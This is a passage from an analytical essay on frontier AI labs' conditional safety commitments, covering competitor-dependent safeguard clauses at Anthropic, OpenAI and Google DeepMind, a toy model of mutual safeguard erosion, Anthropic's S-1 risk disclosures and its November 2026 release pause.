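The appendix has no entry for the last row, which covers the case left over. That case is also the most likely. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic would struggle to show that it was clearly ahead. It would also need strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor, and a single competitor that published little could be enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic has left itself the most freedom in close races, where the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the most corner-cutting.

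Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and a revision in April made clear that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but neither statement requires it to do so.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR thinks Anthropic may have been late to say that it had met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

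### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A year earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had said it could lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

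OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm when a similar model is available without them. If anyone can download a model that explains how to break into a power company, a filter on ChatGPT stops only the attackers who don't know about that model. But two unguarded systems can do more harm than one, particularly if the second is easier to use and has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its conditions hold, when it would profit from deciding that they do.

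Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was less specific. In it, the company warned that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others did the same. Protection against theft is the clearest example, because expensive security at Google achieves less if spies can steal an equally good model from a careless competitor. But the competitor can reason the same way, and if each company waits for the other, neither invests in security.

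OpenAI keeps its full safeguards by default and needs evidence about a rival before it can relax them. Anthropic's appendix imposes a duty to delay only if there is evidence about rivals. When nobody knows what the others are doing, OpenAI's clause therefore requires more caution, at least on paper.

### Two firms watching each other

Clauses like OpenAI's could lower safety even if nobody breaks them. Suppose two firms each have safeguards worth 90 points out of 100, but each underestimates the other's by 10 points because it can't see them clearly. If the other firm's safeguards look weaker, each firm may lower its own to 5 points above its estimate of the other's, and each goes as low as its clause allows. Both firms would estimate the other's safeguards at 80 and drop to 85, then estimate them at 75 and drop to 80, and so on.

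Firm A thinks firm B is at 80, so it drops from 90 to 85. Firm B now thinks firm A is at 75 and drops to 80. Firm A then thinks firm B is at 70 and drops to 75. After three moves each, firm A is at 65 and firm B is at 60. Throughout, each firm believes it is the safer one.

If they underestimated each other by only 3 points, nothing would happen. Firm A would think firm B was at 87, so it could make a change only if it stayed at 92 or above, which is higher than its current level. The slide begins only when the error is larger than the margin. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts therefore matters more than it may seem to, and firms could protect each other by letting outsiders verify their safeguards.

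A firm with Anthropic's clause would react differently to the same uncertainty about a rival's safeguards. If it had strong evidence that the rival's safeguards were at 90, it would have to match them. If the evidence were unclear, the duty would not apply, and the firm could lower its own safeguards to 70 without breaking any promise to delay. The rival might then confirm the drop and lower its safeguards too.

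### A race in the other direction

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks competition can also raise standards. In the "Race to the Top" he describes, a company shows that a safety practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. His best example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

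Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment story but thinks the bargain is bad, because Anthropic draws others into a race for more powerful AI as well as a race for better safety. He considers even Anthropic's own standards far too low. He also suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised.

The recruitment effect is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, who can judge safety work better than most customers can. But it favours practices that researchers notice and that rivals can copy without falling behind, such as outside testing. It does not favour giving up a lead of several months, because a rival that did the same would lose the lead it was competing for.

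### What Anthropic tells investors

In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Its risk section runs to 90 pages, by ABC News' count, and to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company also lists Amodei's reputation as a business risk.

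The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is a poor measure of candour. Companies list risks partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding something. The section also focuses on harm to people who buy the shares, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it includes little about the risks to everyone else.

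Anthropic sounds more like an ordinary company on delay and competition in the filing than in Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz wants much more caution than Anthropic offers, so he may be reading the filing ungenerously. But a company that gives shareholders this warning about rivals also gives them grounds to object if it then waits too long.

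Investors have reason to dislike both delay and failure. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says misbehaving agents could hurt Anthropic through slower deployments, lawsuits, tighter regulation and reduced trust among business customers. He adds that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. If so, Anthropic could lose more customers after one serious accident than a competitor less known for safety would.

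### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

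Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable. None of the promises in its appendix clearly required these steps, so the company seems to have used the freedom its policy allows.

Anthropic looks able to afford the direct cost of delaying its next model. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by Mowshowitz. That is about $1.3 billion a week, so if the model would have raised revenue by 10%, which is a guess, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The larger danger is that customers switch to a competitor during the delay and stay there.

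The delay is also small compared with the company's pace. Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Even if all its work had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks at double speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at last year's pace. Comparisons like this expose a safety-minded company to charges of hypocrisy, and OpenAI would attract less criticism for the same figures.

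Publicity may again have played a part, although Anthropic had already sold the shares. The pause will be a more convincing signal if a competitor releases a clearly better model and Anthropic still waits.
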